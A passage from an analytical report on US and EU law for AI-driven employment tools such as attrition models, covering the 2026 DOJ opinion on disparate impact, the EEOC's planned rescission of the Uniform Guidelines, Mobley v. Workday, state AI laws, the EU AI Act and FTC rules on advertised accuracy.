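An attrition score would predict a clearer outcome than most of these tests, because a resignation is less ambiguous than a supervisor's ranking, even if firms sometimes miscode it. Under the standard in Lopez, a model whose list contains four times as many leavers as a random list would probably count as materially better than chance at predicting resignations. In a promotion case, however, the employer would also have to show that a risk of resigning is a good enough reason to deny someone a promotion, and it could not show this with evidence of accuracy alone. The workers could then propose an alternative,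 such as the same model without the input that creates the disparity.

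## What the law requires in late 2026

The Supreme Court's rulings in Griggs and Albemarle still bind American courts, but the federal agencies that enforced them for decades now reject much of the framework built on them. In June 2026 the Justice Department called the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines unlawful. Several states and the European Union have written their own rules for automated decisions about workers, but few of these rules require evidence that a tool predicts anything.

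### The statutory test

Title VII has included the three-step test that courts apply to disparate-impact claims since 1991. First, workers must prove a disparity. The second step matters most for validation, because the employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, workers can point to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

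The statute defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. An employer therefore has to convince the court that its practice is job-related, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Congress wrote this definition to overturn part of *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, a 1989 Supreme Court ruling that left the burden of persuasion with the workers.

The statute does not define "job related" or "business necessity", and it never mentions validation studies. The detailed rules about samples, job analysis and statistical significance come from the Uniform Guidelines, which courts have treated as persuasive. Almost all of the current dispute is about how much proof employers need to satisfy those two terms.

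### The Justice Department's opinion

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued it on 9 June 2026 in response to a question from the EEOC's chair.

The lawyers argue that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. If unequal results alone can make an employer liable, they reason, employers will adjust their decisions for racial balance to stay out of court. The government would then be indirectly causing racial discrimination that it could not practise directly. Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had broken Title VII by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

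The lawyers read the statute narrowly, as a tool for exposing practices that probably hide intentional discrimination, but do not ask courts to strike it down. They draw three limits from that reading. Employers need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Workers must prove that the specific practice, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity. Workers must also prove that an alternative with less impact would work equally well, taking cost into account, and if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement stands.

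Courts should also presume that selection procedures, such as aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements, are job-related. Only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Guidelines ask for far too much. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. Omitting one without a good reason makes the study incomplete. The Office also says the rules make the employer find out which part of its process caused a disparity, a task the statute leaves to the worker. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who called the requirements "incomprehensible" to the typical employer. In the Office's view, firms pay for expensive studies, pay again to defend them in court, and become less willing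 to try new methods. The Guidelines require a study only where a procedure has adverse impact, but the Office argues that an employer often can't know whether it does without checking results by race and sex.

The cost argument has some force, especially for small firms, which rarely have enough staff for a useful study. The count of 34 is less impressive than it sounds, because an analyst would need all the items the lawyers quote to interpret the result. Those items are a description of the outcome measure and how the employer recorded it, the averages and spread of the scores, and any statistical corrections.

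The lawyers object to the legal duty to validate, and they offer no evidence that unvalidated tests predict performance. Suppose an employer uses a model's score to keep likely leavers out of a leadership programme, and far fewer women qualify as a result. Under the statute as courts have applied it, the employer would have to prove that the score is job-related. Under the opinion, the employer could give the plausible reason that it prefers to train people who will stay. The women would then have to produce an equally good alternative, and the model's accuracy might never come up.

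### The former officials' reply

The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published on 1 July. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has barred both intentional discrimination and practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive.

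The former officials also dispute the opinion's use of precedent. The opinion relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, although the majority had already explained how the two parts of the statute fit together. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a ruling about drawing congressional districts by race, which they consider a different problem. They say the department identified no evidence that the long-standing interpretation pressures employers into race-based decisions.

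They also object to the presumption of job-relatedness, which they say contradicts the statute and would let employers use many criteria without justifying them. They call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems, and fear that the opinion will encourage the use of AI tools that nobody has properly validated.

The former officials have the stronger case on the statute's wording. Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness and defined that word to include the burden of persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with presuming job-relatedness in the employer's favour. The dispute over alternatives is closer. The department's opinion adds the words "equally effective" to the third step, where the statute refers instead to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before Wards Cove. But four justices had used the phrase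 in a 1988 opinion, so the department can argue that Congress preserved it.

The constitutional question is harder to answer because the Supreme Court has acknowledged the tension without resolving it. Validation may reduce some of the pressure that worries the department. An employer with a good validation study can keep a test that produces a disparity, as New Haven could have done, but without a study it has more reason to drop the test because of the racial totals.

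### What has changed and what has not

The EEOC had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims before the opinion, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, welcomed the opinion in the Justice Department press release announcing it.

The government's personnel office, OPM, was the first agency to remove the Guidelines from its own rules. It deleted references to them from federal personnel regulations through an interim rule, and invited comments for 60 days. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the rule took effect on 31 July and changed little for private employers. Federal agencies must still use procedures that are job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis, so the government holds its own hiring to a stricter standard than its lawyers would apply to private firms.

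The EEOC's copy of the Guidelines is the one that matters to private employers. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two plans. One would rescind the interpretive parts, including the validation framework, through a final rule projected for November 2026 and projected to take effect in January 2027. The other would end the duty to keep validation records and data by race, sex and ethnicity, but it must first go through public comment. The EEOC sent the rescission to the White House for review in October, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency is close to withdrawing the Guidelines.

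The projected dates are targets, and the Guidelines remain in the regulations until a final rule removing them takes effect. The rescission's number in the government's public list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, is 3046-AB43. The EEOC says its action would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

Completing the rescission would not change the statute. The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies, but courts can disagree with it. The department cites *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) as a reason to reject the EEOC's interpretation. In that case, the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves, so they owe no deference to the department's interpretation either.

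Private workers can also still sue. A worker first files a charge with the EEOC, but can go to court even if the agency declines to pursue it. State agencies can enforce their own laws. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that labour economists and lawyers therefore advise employers to keep monitoring the results of their selection tools.

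Withdrawing the Guidelines would also take away what the National Law Review describes as an accepted way for employers to prove job-relatedness. Employers would still have to prove it in private suits but would be less sure what a judge would accept. Judges may continue to follow the same principles, since those rest on professional practice and precedent. An employer that throws away its validation records because no rule requires them could end up like the paper mill in Albemarle, whose unrecorded earlier study carried no weight.

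### Age claims and *Mobley v. Workday*

The Office of Legal Counsel expressly leaves age discrimination aside. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), and the office says these claims don't raise the same constitutional problems because age classifications are less constitutionally suspect than racial ones.

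Attrition models can easily cause problems under this law. Suppose a firm has 400 employees aged 40 or over and 600 younger ones, and its model counts retirement as leaving. The model flags 30% of the older group and 15% of the younger, and the firm keeps flagged people out of a training programme. The selection rate is then 70% for the older group and 85% for the younger, an impact ratio of 0.82. That passes the four-fifths rule, but *z* is about 5.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The employer could defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This defence is easier than business necessity, and the employer need not show that it looked for a less harmful alternative.

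The most closely watched case about software of this kind is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal district court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and none hired him. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants by race, age and disability.

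Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to dismiss the case because it was not the employer. In July 2024 she rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, since he had not alleged that it found workers for employers. But the discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and she accepted that Workday could be one if employers had given it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. She distinguished this from a spreadsheet, which only sorts applicants by the criteria an employer enters. She reasoned that it made no difference whether software or a person rejected the candidates. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims go ahead.

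In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective for the age claim. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and did not receive a recommendation. Members have to opt in. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejected applications in that period, and argued that a collective might contain hundreds of millions of people. The judge did not regard the group's size as a reason to withhold notice. She reasoned that the members had in common that the same recommendation system had allegedly disadvantaged them.

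Neither order decided whether the software disadvantages older people or whether Workday was any employer's agent. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss asks only whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true, and preliminary approval of a collective requires little evidence. The orders also did not address whether the scores predict job performance, which would matter only after the applicants had proved a disparity.

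The case also has a weakness that an attrition case would not have. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age statute's disparate-impact provision protects employees but not outside applicants. Those rulings do not bind a court in California, but they show that the question is contested. Current employees are clearly covered, because Smith concerned the pay of serving police officers.

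If courts accept the agency theory, the design of an attrition product could affect the vendor's liability. Software that automatically removes flagged employees from a promotion list does part of the employer's traditional work. Software that shows managers a percentage and leaves the decision to them looks more like the spreadsheet, although the difference is hard to see if a manager always follows the percentage.

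### State rules

California has two sets of rules. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. Employers must keep the related data for four years. The regulations do not require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, and how good and recent the testing was. Their definition of an employer's agent is close to Judge Lin's. An employer whose tool has a disparate impact must justify the tool as job-related, so it can use validity evidence as a defence.

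The other set of rules, from the state's privacy agency, covers automated decisions, and employers subject to it must comply from January 2027. They have to tell workers before using the technology for significant decisions such as promotion or dismissal, explain how it works on request, and in some cases let people opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out from a system that allocates work or pay if the system works for its intended purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This is one of the few state provisions that give an employer a direct reason to check whether its software works, although it does not specify what evidence would show this.

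Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions about hiring, promotion, selection for training, discipline or dismissal, and they must tell workers when they use AI for these purposes. The act also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. The distance between home and work also depends on where a worker lives, so a vendor whose attrition model uses it should check how closely it correlates with race. Illinois does not require a validation study.

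Colorado's 2024 AI act was the broadest state law of its kind. As passed, it required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, conduct regular impact assessments, and notify the people affected. The assessments had to include the measures used to judge a system's performance, which could have produced some evidence of accuracy. Legislators have since amended the act, first postponing its effective date from February to June 2026, so summaries of the original text are a poor guide to employers' current duties.

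### European rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence of accuracy before use. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for decisions about promotion, dismissal or task allocation, or for monitoring or evaluating workers. Providers of these systems will have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state the accuracy measures in the instructions, and examine their data for bias. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using one. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties for employment systems to 2 December 2027.

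The requirements have gaps from a psychologist's point of view. The act sets no minimum accuracy, and providers of employment tools normally assess their own compliance. An attrition score used only to prompt career conversations may also fall outside the high-risk category, depending on the vendor's stated purpose for the product.

Since February 2025, EU law has prohibited employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A system like the one Sun studied, which read employees' facial expressions from ceiling cameras, would be very hard to use lawfully in an EU office, however well it predicted departures.

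The platform work directive covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must tell workers about their automated monitoring and decision systems, and must evaluate the effects of those systems on working conditions and equal treatment at least every two years. A human has to make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review. The Deliveroo riders in Bologna could have asked why the software ranked them as it did, but the directive does not require a platform to prove that a reliability score measures reliability.

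| Rules | Evidence of validity | Evidence of fairness | Notice to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, civil rights | Only as a defence | Not required, but testing helps a defence | No |
| California, privacy | To refuse some opt-outs | To refuse some opt-outs | Yes |
| Illinois | No | Bans discriminatory effects; no set test | Yes |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Performance measures in the impact assessment | Yes | Yes |
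| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Accuracy, but no set threshold | Yes, checks for bias in data | Yes |
| EU platform work directive | No | Yes, every two years | Yes |

The annual bias audit that New York City requires would sit with the rules that demand fairness evidence and notice.

### Advertised accuracy

Advertising law applies to the vendor's claims, whether or not the product harms any group. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the commission has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A vendor that advertises a percentage must already have evidence for it. If the advertisement cites a particular kind of proof, such as a study of 50 customers, the vendor must have at least that. The law also protects businesses as buyers.

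Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the commission has given up discrimination cases based on unequal effects without intent. Its power to act against false accuracy claims doesn't depend on disparate impact.

For example, Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission's complaint, announced in April 2025, the company had trained the underlying model only on academic writing, and on general text it was right just 53% of the time. The settlement, which became final that August, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence.

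An attrition vendor can make the same mistake by testing a model on one call centre's records and advertising the result to hospitals. The commission can treat even a true figure as misleading, because it considers what a reasonable buyer would take the figure to mean. A personnel chief who reads "95% accurate at predicting resignations" will assume that the model finds people who resign, but if 5% of staff resign, a model that flags nobody is also 95% accurate.

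An employer cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act itself, and the commission pursues only a small fraction of doubtful claims. A buyer gets more reliable protection by asking for the study behind the advertised figure and writing the figure into the contract. For instance, the vendor could agree to a refund if fewer than 30% of the employees the model flags on 1 January resign within twelve months, provided managers do not see the scores.
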